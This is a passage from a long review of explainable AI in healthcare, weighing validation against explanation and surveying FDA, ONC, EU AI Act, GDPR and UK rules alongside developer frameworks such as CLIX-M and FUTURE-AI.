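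This is an objection to how developers usually test models, and a strict version of the Validation View can accept it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, want tests in many populations to show that a model improves patient outcomes and does not disproportionately harm marginalised groups. A model that passed them would be much more like a drug.

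Some differences between drugs and algorithms would remain. Pierce and colleagues cite the point that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A trial of one version may therefore provide little evidence about how well the next version works, or how well the same version works in a hospital with different scanners. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) think X-ray machines are a better comparison than drugs. Only trained specialists may operate X-ray machines, because hospitals want people who understand how the machines can fail.

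Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, point out that we know which chemical reactions produce a laboratory result, but we can't explain any individual result. Doctors act on these results every day. Comparing models to laboratory tests supports training clinicians in how a model works and where it fails, which is less than the Explanation View demands.

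### Knowing what the output means

Test results are of little use to a doctor who doesn't know what the model predicts. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, among models that predict it. Most of the models were described as using the same international definition, but many left out urine output, the indicator in that definition that best predicts how patients will fare.

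Even models that include urine output can count it differently. One might require less than 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight in every hour for 12 hours, and another less than 6 ml per kilogram over the whole 12 hours. A patient who produces 0.4 ml per kilogram in each of 11 hours and 0.6 ml per kilogram in the remaining hour has a total of 5 ml per kilogram, so she has kidney injury by the second rule but not by the first. The models could also differ in whether they use her measured weight, an estimate, or an ideal weight for her age and sex.

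A doctor can't decide how to respond to a warning without knowing which rule it is based on. Pierce and colleagues therefore treat clear definitions as a condition for using any such system. Developers can meet this condition with good documentation, even if they can't explain any of the system's predictions.

### False reassurance about a single case

Ghassemi and colleagues also argue that current explanation methods can't meet the requirements of the Explanation View. They accept that these methods can help people study a model's general behaviour. But when the methods are applied to one patient, the user often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition.

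A heatmap, for example, doesn't show which feature of a highlighted area mattered, so a radiologist will probably assume that the model used the feature she would have used. Holm calls this the interpretability gap and suggests closing it with a written description of the relevant features. But the description would also have to be faithful to how the model reached its answer, and the explanations that medical language models write often leave out what determined their answers.

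Cinà and colleagues reply that the gap mainly affects images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. In a health record, a clinician knows what glucose and body mass index are, so she can judge whether it was sensible for the model to rely on them. This is a good answer to the interpretability gap, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful. The impossibility theorems show that she generally can't infer from a SHAP value for glucose whether the predicted risk would rise if her patient's glucose rose.

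The false-hope critique is therefore a strong objection to post hoc explanations of single cases, but it does not apply to readable scores such as 2HELPS2B, because the clinician sees the actual calculation.

### Why an average may not be enough

Supporters of explanation argue that clinicians have to justify decisions about individual patients, while validation only measures how a model performs across many. Suppose a model is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of its 50 errors occur among the 100 patients with pacemakers. It is right for about 99% of the other patients but only 60% of those with pacemakers. A doctor who knows only the overall figure of 95% would trust the model far too much for a patient with a pacemaker.

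The doctor might notice the fault if a faithful heatmap highlighted the pacemaker. Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors like this one, since random errors are much harder to spot. But developers could also find the fault by testing the model separately on patients with pacemakers, which would tell the doctor how well it performs for them. The case for explanation is strongest for patient groups that nobody thought to test.

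The same objection applies to drugs. A trial shows how often a drug works, but the doctor usually can't tell whether it will work for her patient. If an average justifies a prescription, supporters of explanation need to say why it can't justify acting on a prediction. Their best answer is probably that doctors know a lot about who should not take a drug, whereas a black box can fail because of a scanner setting or a line in the notes that no doctor would think to check.

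*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* compares black-box models to clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, and doctors still use them responsibly by considering the rest of the patient's situation. However, a guideline usually names the patients it covers and gives some reasons, so a doctor can see why it might not suit a particular patient.

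### Consent and the patient's values

Amann and colleagues argue that patients need reasons too. Informed consent requires understandable information about a treatment and its risks, and they doubt that a doctor can provide this if her recommendation comes from a black box. Developers may also have trained the model for a goal that the patient doesn't share, such as maximizing her chance of survival when she cares more about avoiding suffering. Amann and colleagues fear a return to paternalism, in which patients merely watch as others decide.

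This patient needs to know what the model is designed to achieve. She wouldn't learn this from SHAP bars, because they show how the inputs affected the output, not whether survival was the right outcome to predict. She needs the documentation and a doctor who asks what matters to her. Holm makes a related point about a patient who rejects a treatment because it would end an activity she loves. A prediction can't settle what is best for her, even if it is accurate and comes with an explanation.

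Holm's main example, from Bjerring and Busch, poses a harder problem for the Validation View. A model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the model is very accurate but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm thinks this falls short of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together using the best evidence. He concedes that validation may be enough for some other medical decisions.

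The woman is right to want a reason, but an explanation of the model may not give her one. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a judgement was reached, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgement is good. A faithful explanation might be that the size of her tumour raised the operation's score. To decide, she would also want to know how often cancer returns after each treatment in women like her. An unfaithful explanation would be worse than none, because she would consent to major surgery for a reason that played no part in the recommendation.

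Holm replies to such worries that science often relies on simplified models to explain things. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them, yet it helps us understand how gases behave. Physicists, however, know when the law is accurate enough to use. Users rarely know this about heatmaps, and Holm accepts that the real challenge is to develop explanations that meet this standard.

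Blackman and Veerapen, whose 2025 review makes the comparison with guidelines, see a double standard in the consent argument. By one estimate they cite, up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, yet nobody concludes that these patients can't consent to treatment. The comparison with unexplained symptoms is only partly fair, because a doctor who tells a patient that the cause is unknown can still describe what she has ruled out and how, which she can't do for a black box.

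### Unexplained advice and automated decisions

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They argue that many authors fail to distinguish two uses of a black box. In one, the model's output decides what happens to the patient. In the other, a clinician considers the output along with her examination, other tests and the patient's wishes. Blackman and Veerapen find the arguments against the first use compelling and those against the second unconvincing.

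*“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI allocates medical resources. If a doctor refuses a patient an intensive care bed on the advice of a black box, the patient can ask for the doctor's reasons, but if the black box alone decides, the patient gets no reasons that they could challenge. The trade publication HealthExec reports that even Babic and colleagues, who think the enthusiasm for explainable AI in health care is overstated, would give up some accuracy for a readable model where fair procedure is at stake.

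But the distinction depends on what clinicians do with the advice. If a doctor nearly always accepts the model's ranking, her reason for refusing the bed is simply that the score was low. The experiments on over-reliance suggest this could easily happen. A hospital that relies on the distinction should therefore measure how often its staff overrule the model, and whether they do so when it is wrong.

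### Could a less accurate model be better for patients?

Hatherley and colleagues use London's own phrase against London's position, arguing that always preferring the most accurate model may itself be a "lethal prejudice." Clinicians may ignore a black-box model, and then it can't help patients. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Research finds this tendency, called algorithm aversion, especially among experts, after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque to them.

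This could outweigh accuracy. Suppose clinicians alone are right for 80% of patients and are equally likely to follow the advice whether it is right or wrong.

| | Advice is correct | Clinicians follow it | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 92% | 30% of the time | 83.6% |
| Readable model | 88% | 80% of the time | 86.4% |

The readable model gives better overall results despite its lower accuracy, but the black box would do better if clinicians followed it more than about 53% of the time. The argument therefore needs evidence that clinicians use readable models more, and the mixed results on explanations and trust don't settle whether they do. A hospital might also persuade its staff to use the black box by showing them good trial results.

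Accuracy can matter less when the clinician checks the output anyway. Hatherley and colleagues quote a pathologist who said of a tool that points out suspicious areas of a slide that "it doesn't have to be very accurate." This is reasonable for false alarms, which the pathologist can dismiss, but a missed tumour is more dangerous if she looks less carefully at the unmarked areas.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true, but developers choose among the models they have managed to train, not among all possible models. On tables of patient data, the readable ones have sometimes done as well as black boxes.

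### Today's patient and future patients

Pierce and colleagues offer a compromise. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit has to act immediately, and they think accuracy is usually enough to justify following a system's advice if it is more accurate than her other tools. They admit that she can't tell from its accuracy when the system is wrong about a particular patient. They also think researchers should keep looking for causes, for the sake of future patients.

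Their example is kidney injury in patients with sepsis, many of whom die. Even if a new drug completely prevented the kidney injury, nobody could predict how many lives it would save, because sepsis also kills in other ways. An accurate prediction model wouldn't help, because it can rely on the association between kidney injury and death without showing whether one causes the other. Researchers would have to find out how many of the deaths the kidney injury causes, and then confirm in a trial that preventing it saves lives.

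This argument calls for an explanation of the disease, which post hoc methods don't provide. Cinà and colleagues describe a more direct benefit of explaining the model. Developers who find that a model relies on something clinically implausible can discard it before running a slow and expensive clinical trial.

### What could settle the dispute

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Cinà and colleagues, who want more explainable AI, insist that it can't replace rigorous testing. Ghassemi and colleagues, who oppose using current explanations to justify individual decisions, accept that these explanations can help developers. Both sides could also accept London's demand that hospitals use a model only for tasks on which it has proved accurate. They still disagree about models that have passed demanding tests, only advise clinicians and have no faithful explanation.

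Supporters of validation should change their minds if trials showed that patients did better when clinicians used a well-tested model with explanations than when they used the same model without them. They should also reconsider if models that had passed demanding tests harmed patients through faults that an explanation would have exposed.

The case for explanation would be weaker if even faithful explanations didn't help clinicians recognise wrong advice, or if clinicians caught just as many errors when they were only warned which patients the model performs badly for. A trial in which unexplained advice clearly improved patients' health would also weaken the claim that clinicians need reasons to use a model well. Such a result wouldn't refute Holm's argument about shared decisions, which concerns what a doctor owes her patient as well as how the patient fares. Researchers could still ask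 women facing a choice like the one about breast surgery which information helped them decide, and whether it included an explanation of the model.

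## What do regulators require?

Regulators have to decide which products hospitals may use before trials settle whether a well-tested model also needs an explanation. Their rules differ in what must be explained and to whom. An American doctor may need to see which variables influenced a recommendation, a European hospital needs enough information to interpret a score, and some European patients can ask for the reasons behind a decision.

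### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In December 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that professionals use to support their decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on this exemption. The FDA issued it on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January with a version that makes a minor correction. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

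- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from sensors, such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports the decisions of a health professional, not a patient, and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

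Only the last of these, the review condition, is about explanation. Software that fails a condition is still allowed, but its manufacturer has to follow the rules for devices.

Software that analyses images or signals is regulated as a device, however well it explains its output. This includes a chest X-ray network with good heatmaps and the prototype network that classifies EEG samples. A calculator that adds up the 2HELPS2B score from a specialist's written findings has a better chance of exemption because it doesn't process the EEG itself.

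The FDA also doesn't accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. It treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. Our two-sign model of intensive care risk would therefore be a device too, although a doctor could read all of it in seconds.

The FDA illustrates these limits with pairs of examples. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for the software on the left, but it would for the version on the right.

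| Device rules not enforced | Device rules enforced |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
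| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate treatment |

In each example on the left, the software gives a single answer. Exempt software is supposed to offer a choice of options, but the FDA makes an allowance when only one is clinically appropriate.

### What the doctor must be able to review

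For the review condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. They should list the inputs and explain in plain language why each is relevant and how to obtain it. They should also summarise the method, describe the data well enough for a doctor to judge whether her own patients are similar, and report the results of validation studies, including any patient groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. The output should include relevant information about the individual patient and show what is unknown, such as a missing test result.

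Most of this is documentation. The part about the individual patient comes closest to explaining an output, and two of the FDA's examples show what the agency expects. One program, which meets the review condition, analyses the age and daily step count of patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and suggests follow-up options, such as a CT scan or an office visit. Besides documenting its method, it shows the patient's averages next to those of similar patients and warns the doctor if step counts are missing for some days.

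The other program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and disclose its purpose, intended users and overall performance. The FDA still considers it a device, for three reasons. The doctor can't tell which information the program takes from the patient's record. She doesn't know whether the training and validation data were independent, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. She also can't see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

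A SHAP plot could formally fill this last gap. The FDA accepts AI methods and proprietary software, and it doesn't require an interpretable model. It also sets no test of whether the list of key variables accurately reflects how the model works. Given the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for SHAP, a doctor could have the list and still be unable to meaningfully review the basis of the recommendation.

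A developer who relies on a post hoc explanation therefore takes a legal risk. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises that the more of a "black box" the software is to professionals, the greater the risk that the FDA will classify it as a device. The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the review condition in other ways.

The condition also covers only what the software allows a doctor to do, whether or not she does it. The FDA acknowledges that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions and thinks the danger is greatest when time is short. But in the experiment with deliberately biased AI, explanations also failed to protect clinicians who weren't treating an emergency. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests. Such a test would be more convincing if it included wrong recommendations and measured how many of them doctors rejected.

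### Software that is a device

If a product fails the review condition, the FDA evaluates its safety and effectiveness, but the manufacturer doesn't have to make the model explainable. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for machine learning devices like these. Under these nonbinding principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. "When available" leaves room for a network whose logic nobody can describe.

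American law thus puts more pressure on developers to explain their software if they want to avoid device regulation than if they accept it. This is close to the Validation View, because testing can make up for a missing explanation. Accepting testing in place of an explanation is reasonable only if the testing is demanding.

### Model cards, introduced and withdrawn

American hospitals also get prediction models through their electronic health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies these systems. Nearly all hospitals use a certified system, so ONC's certification rules affect them.

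In 2024 ONC began requiring developers to disclose information, which it calls source attributes, about the decision support tools they supply with certified systems. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these attributes include the tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, descriptions of the training and test data, and who paid for its development. Developers also had to disclose whether a tool used certain data on demographics or social circumstances. They had to make all this available to users in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to a nutrition label.

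A model card doesn't explain why a particular patient triggered an alert, so developers could not have satisfied the rule with a heatmap or a SHAP plot. But the card contains much of what the clinicians using Sendak and colleagues' sepsis tool wanted to know.

ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. It proposed the change in December 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). ONC published the final rule, which omits many of the other cuts it had proposed, on 28 October 2026, and the rule takes effect on 28 December.

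The final rule removes source attributes for predictive models and for tools that apply published evidence. For the evidence-based tools, this ends a much older duty to display a source or citation for their advice, which certified systems have had since the 2012 requirements, according to ONC's history of the rule in the Federal Register (2025). Developers of predictive models also no longer have to meet the certification rule's requirements on managing the models' risks.

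ONC's reason, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), is that most clinical users did not engage with the information, as developers reported. This is plausible, but it comes from the companies that had to produce the model cards. Clinical users are also the wrong readers to measure, because a doctor has little reason to open a description of the training data at every alert, whereas a hospital committee might read it once, before deciding whether to switch the model on.

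Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Hospital and clinician groups objected that this leaves them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). A large hospital can probably insist on good answers, but a small rural one may lack both the staff to ask questions and the bargaining power to get answers. Developers who want the FDA's exemption must still give professionals much of what was on the model card. ONC has indicated it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

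### The European Union's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, so the Act does not oblige every clinical AI system to explain its reasoning, although some medical papers claim that it does. Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* describes two ways for a medical device to become high-risk. The first, which is the most relevant for hospitals, covers software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. The second covers devices whose use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. One example is a mental health app that reads emotions from a patient's face.

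Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that provide information relevant to explaining the output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it.

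A post hoc explanation can help a manufacturer meet these duties, and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as a consideration. But neither article requires an account of how the model reached each output, and a heatmap alone wouldn't satisfy them. To interpret a warning of kidney injury, for example, a doctor also needs the model's definition of the condition, which belongs in the instructions.

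These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date gives manufacturers an extra year for medical devices that are high-risk because they need assessment by a notified body.

Industry associations wanted the amendment to make manufacturers subject only to medical device law, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, and the European Parliament proposed moving devices to a different part of the Act to achieve this. The final compromise left devices where they were, so manufacturers must comply with both the Act and medical device law. Guidance from the EU's medical device coordination group, MDCG (2025), had already described the two as applying simultaneously, and it lets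 manufacturers combine some of the work.

### Which patients can ask for an explanation?

Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that a deployer makes about them on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

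The right covers only systems on the Annex III list, as the European Commission's *Article 86* confirms. A network that detects cancer on scans is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, not because its use is on that list, so its patients have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The medical uses on the list mostly concern access to care, such as classifying emergency calls, triaging emergency patients and assessing who is eligible for public healthcare services.

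The Copenhagen system for detecting cardiac arrests would probably be on the list, because it assessed emergency calls. If such a system raised no alert, the dispatcher sent no ambulance, and the patient later asked why, the emergency service would have to explain what part the software played and what else the decision rested on, such as the caller's description of normal breathing. It wouldn't have to explain how the network weighted the caller's words. The dispatcher's account might therefore satisfy Article 86 without any explanation of the model. A list of influential words wouldn't be enough, because it would leave out what the dispatcher did.

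Some triage software falls under both headings. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that the Commission accepts in its draft that emergency triage systems may also be medical devices. Article 86 refers to the list, which suggests that patients keep the right in these cases, but manufacturers and hospitals will need the final guidelines to be sure.

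### Automated decisions under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to hospitals. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such a decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If a doctor weighs a prediction together with her own examination, the decision isn't fully automated, so this right normally doesn't apply.

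It could arise if the doctor's involvement is only a formality. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. A hospital whose doctors accept nearly every score might struggle to argue that the doctors make the decisions.

In another credit case, in February 2025, the Court said that the company must explain to the person, in an understandable way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

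This suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, so a post hoc explanation fits the GDPR better than the other laws discussed here. The company must also describe what it "actually applied", which means the explanation must be faithful to the model. The American guidance has no such requirement. A SHAP plot that doesn't state its reference population would be harder to defend. Neither case was about medicine, so it is uncertain how courts would apply these rulings to a hospital.

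### The United Kingdom

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has studied explainability with manufacturers before deciding on new rules. It did this through the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which companies work with the regulator to find where existing rules don't suit their products. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with four companies, and a second phase followed until March 2026. When it announced the pilot's results, the MHRA named the explainability of AI decisions among the areas where regulation could improve.

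The pilot included a workshop on explainability with people from the regulator, the National Health Service (NHS), industry and universities. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* presents the results as an overview of the discussion, not formal policy, so manufacturers don't have to follow it. The Airlock's findings will inform recommendations to a national commission on AI regulation in healthcare.

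A companion report, MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report*, describes explainability as the ability to "state clearly how and why" a system arrives at an output. As a legal requirement, this would be stricter than Article 86, which requires an explanation of only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A Grad-CAM map would probably fail because it shows only a location. A language model could pass by clearly stating an unfaithful reason, so the requirement would also need a test of fidelity.

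Two NHS clinical safety standards already apply to health software in England. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy the software. Both groups must put a qualified clinician in charge of safety, log the ways the software could harm patients, and make a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable. The standards don't require an explanation of individual outputs.

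A manufacturer can still include an explanation in the safety case as a way to control a risk. For example, it might list "the radiologist accepts a missed pneumothorax" as a hazard and a heatmap as the safeguard. It would then need evidence that radiologists catch more of the network's mistakes with the heatmap than without it. This is stricter than only requiring the product to come with an explanation, and the experiments with neurosurgeons and radiologists suggest that many heatmaps would not meet this standard.

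## What do the practical frameworks ask developers to do?

A manufacturer that wants to list an explanation as a safeguard has to decide what to build and how to test it, and the laws give little detail on either. Researchers have therefore written development frameworks, which are sets of steps, criteria or reporting items for building and assessing clinical algorithms. The frameworks have no legal force, and each covers a different part of the work: designing the algorithm, assessing its explanations, managing its risks or reporting studies of it.

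### What clinicians want and what developers build

Several frameworks draw on interviews with ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked the six from intensive care to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about. The four from the emergency department imagined a triage score that rated a patient who looked well as high-risk.

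The clinicians wanted explanations mainly so that they could justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They hoped to see:

- the inputs behind this patient's prediction, and those that matter most across all patients
- how certain the model is, perhaps with alarms only when it is very certain, because they already get too many
- which change in the patient's condition led to the prediction
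- what information the model lacks, such as part of the patient's history
- a method that resembles the way they weigh evidence themselves.

The clinicians would accept a less accurate model if they knew why it performed badly. They were interested in comparing a patient with similar past patients when making a diagnosis, but saw little use for such comparisons when they had to act quickly.

Tonekaboni and colleagues use these answers to derive three tests for an explanation. It should suit the task. It should also lead to some action, so telling a doctor that age raised the risk is pointless if she would do the same for a patient of any age. Finally, it should change when the prediction changes, but not when developers alter irrelevant details of the design.

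The clinicians had only imagined the tools they described, and most already knew something about machine learning. But *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2024), a wider synthesis of interview studies, also found that people consider explanations crucial, particularly when the AI disagrees with the clinician.

Clinicians in Zurich reacted differently when they were shown an explanation. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, followed the joint design of a tool for a neurological intensive care unit that predicts delayed cerebral ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm. The developers used SHAP values to show how much each laboratory result added to the risk at each moment. One senior physician found the contributions of familiar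 grading scales sensible but had no use for the changing laboratory values, saying "I am not a mathematician." The physician wanted to know what staff had done on the day the risk rose, whether the patient had then developed ischaemia, and whether a drug would lower the risk.

Bienefeld and colleagues identify three differences between developers and clinicians. Developers wanted people to understand the model, while clinicians wanted to know whether its result made clinical sense. Developers regarded the data as the most reliable source, but clinicians gave more weight to the patient, because the tool couldn't detect that someone had stopped moving an arm. Developers also hoped to discover new patterns, whereas clinicians trusted established knowledge. One doctor doubted a prediction because it relied on a high white blood cell count, which they had never heard was linked to this condition.

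The study reports 112 participants, which equals the sum of its 95 survey responses, six focus group members and 11 interviews, so it may count some people more than once. It names only four developers, so the differences may reflect one team more than the profession.

Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, describe a similar mismatch across the field. Researchers mostly work on feature attributions, while patients want to know what a prediction means for their health and treatment. Physicians tend to reject a tool that makes them enter data twice, however well it performs.

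### Designing the algorithm

Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, turn the Toronto clinicians' wishes into tasks that developers can complete before a clinical study. They group the tasks under two principles, Transparent Design and Operable Design.

Transparent Design covers what people can find out about the model. For each prediction, developers should be able to show which inputs contributed most and over what period, such as a decline in the patient's consciousness over six hours. If the model combines doctors' notes with vital signs, they should show how much each source contributed. For the model as a whole, they should document its structure, the patients it was trained on and its most important inputs. They should also test whether the explanations are faithful to the model and stay stable when the input changes slightly.

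Operable Design covers whether the model behaves reliably. One part is calibration, which means that predicted risks match the observed rates. To measure it, developers sort patients into groups with similar predictions and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |predicted risk − observed rate|

Here n is the number of patients in a group and N is the total. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk for 800 patients, of whom 4% deteriorate, and a 30% risk for 200 patients, of whom 20% deteriorate. The error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percentage points, even though the model overstates the risk by half for the patients most likely to set off an alarm. Developers should therefore also report the error for each group.

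Developers also need to measure the uncertainty in a model's predictions and find its source. The case itself may be ambiguous, or the model may have learned from too few similar patients, in which case it should be able to withhold a prediction. Finally, developers test how the model handles missing data, how its performance varies between patient groups, and whether it still works on later patients or at another hospital.

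Bakumenko and colleagues avoid calling the result explainable. Developers can't know whether an explanation is usable or useful until clinicians have tried it. The two principles also leave the choice of algorithm open, so a team could follow both with a black box model and SHAP.

FUTURE-AI, a guideline that Lekadir and colleagues published in 2025, covers the stages from design to monitoring after release. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, 117 experts from 50 countries developed its six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Its 30 practices include recording predictions with clinicians' decisions, giving users calibrated information about uncertainty, and regularly checking for drift, a change in performance over time. Like much of Operable Design, these practices help a hospital check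 an algorithm without explaining individual outputs.

An older paper, *Ideal algorithms in healthcare* (Loftus, Tighe and colleagues, 2022), gives developers a checklist of four criteria for an explainable algorithm. The algorithm conveys the relative importance of its inputs, its developers describe what it has learned, clinicians can work through its process in their heads, and the intended audience finds the explanation relevant. An algorithm that meets some but not all of these is "partially" explainable. A black box that only ranks its inputs would therefore get the same grade as a points score that meets every criterion except relevance to its audience.

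Loftus and colleagues also want an algorithm's complexity to match its task. They describe the features of an ideal algorithm as independent, but if a task needs a very complex model, clinicians may not be able to work through that model in their heads.

### Assessing the explanation

Other frameworks are for judging existing explanations. Jin and colleagues' 2023 guidelines for medical images use five criteria: understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness, plausibility and computational efficiency. Lago and colleagues object that most of these criteria require human assessors, which burdens manufacturers and regulators.

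*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist of 14 items in four categories, for tables of patient data as well as images.

| Category | Item | How developers assess or report it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 1. Purpose | State what the explanation is for |
| Clinical attributes | 2. Domain relevance | Rating from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant" |
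| | 3. Coherence | Rating from "very incoherent" to "very coherent" |
| | 4. Actionability | Rating from "not actionable" to "highly actionable" |
| Decision attributes | 5. Correctness | Share of explanations that match a known right answer |
| | 6. Confidence | Spread of results over resampled data or retrained models |
| | 7. Consistency | Agreement on which inputs matter and in which direction |
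| | 8. Robustness | How they combined several explanation methods, if they did |
| | 9. Causal validity | Whether the explanation captures causes |
| Model attributes | 10. Narrative reasoning | Links between explanations and the course of patients' illnesses |
| | 11. Bias and fairness | Whether inputs such as race have a disproportionate influence |
| | 12. Troubleshooting | Main inputs in correct predictions compared with wrong ones |
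| | 13. Interpretation | Findings in the light of earlier research |
| | 14. Limitations | What the explanation can't do |

Clinicians score the three clinical attributes on four-point scales, and data scientists assess the decision and model attributes. Several clinicians should rate each explanation, because experts reason differently. Developers then report how the ratings were distributed. They shouldn't merge the three attributes into one score, since an input can score high on one and low on another. A long hospital stay, for example, is a relevant sign that a patient may deteriorate, but a doctor can't change it.

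Brankovic and colleagues call CLIX-M provisional and plan to revise it with a wider panel of experts. The paper also has some inconsistencies to fix. Item 3 is "reasonableness" in the summary table but "coherence" in the text, and item 10 is listed under model attributes in the table but under decision attributes in the text.

A more serious gap is that none of the 14 items requires developers to check an explanation's fidelity to the model, for instance by deleting the inputs the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. The suggested measures of correctness for images compare a heatmap with regions that experts already consider relevant, so they measure plausibility. An explanation could therefore rate well on every item and still misdescribe what the model did.

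Combining explanation methods, as item 8 allows, may not help either. Occlusion and SHAP measure different things, so an average of their results would measure neither.

The framework from Lago and colleagues does include fidelity. It ends with an explainability card that manufacturers could supply with an imaging product. The card's descriptive half lists the explanation method and its software version, the intended users, the task and the model. It also describes how the manufacturer validated the explanation and when the method fails.

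The other half reports results for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. The manufacturer scores the first three from stored images, using measures such as overlap for plausibility and weight randomisation for fidelity. Medical professionals then judge usefulness, including whether they can understand the explanation and whether it addresses the clinical task.

An explanation is supposed to pass the first three tests before clinicians see it, but the framework sets no pass marks. Lago and colleagues leave the marks to be defined and justified for each use, which is sensible because a tumour detector and a breast density tool have different requirements. But a manufacturer could then choose a pass mark after seeing its results. The framework also isn't FDA policy, so a good card doesn't guarantee a favourable FDA decision.

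### Safety files and study reports

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) presents the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework, which has five checkpoints and adds explanations to the safety documents that DCB0129 and DCB0160 already require. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, so the framework isn't an official NHS publication.

| Checkpoint | Evidence from explanations | Document |
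|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Which inputs dominate across all patients | Hazard log |
| Validation | Whether explanations of single cases make clinical sense | Risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | Summary linking the evidence to the remaining risks | Safety case |
| Monitoring after release | Whether explanations change over time | Monitoring reports |

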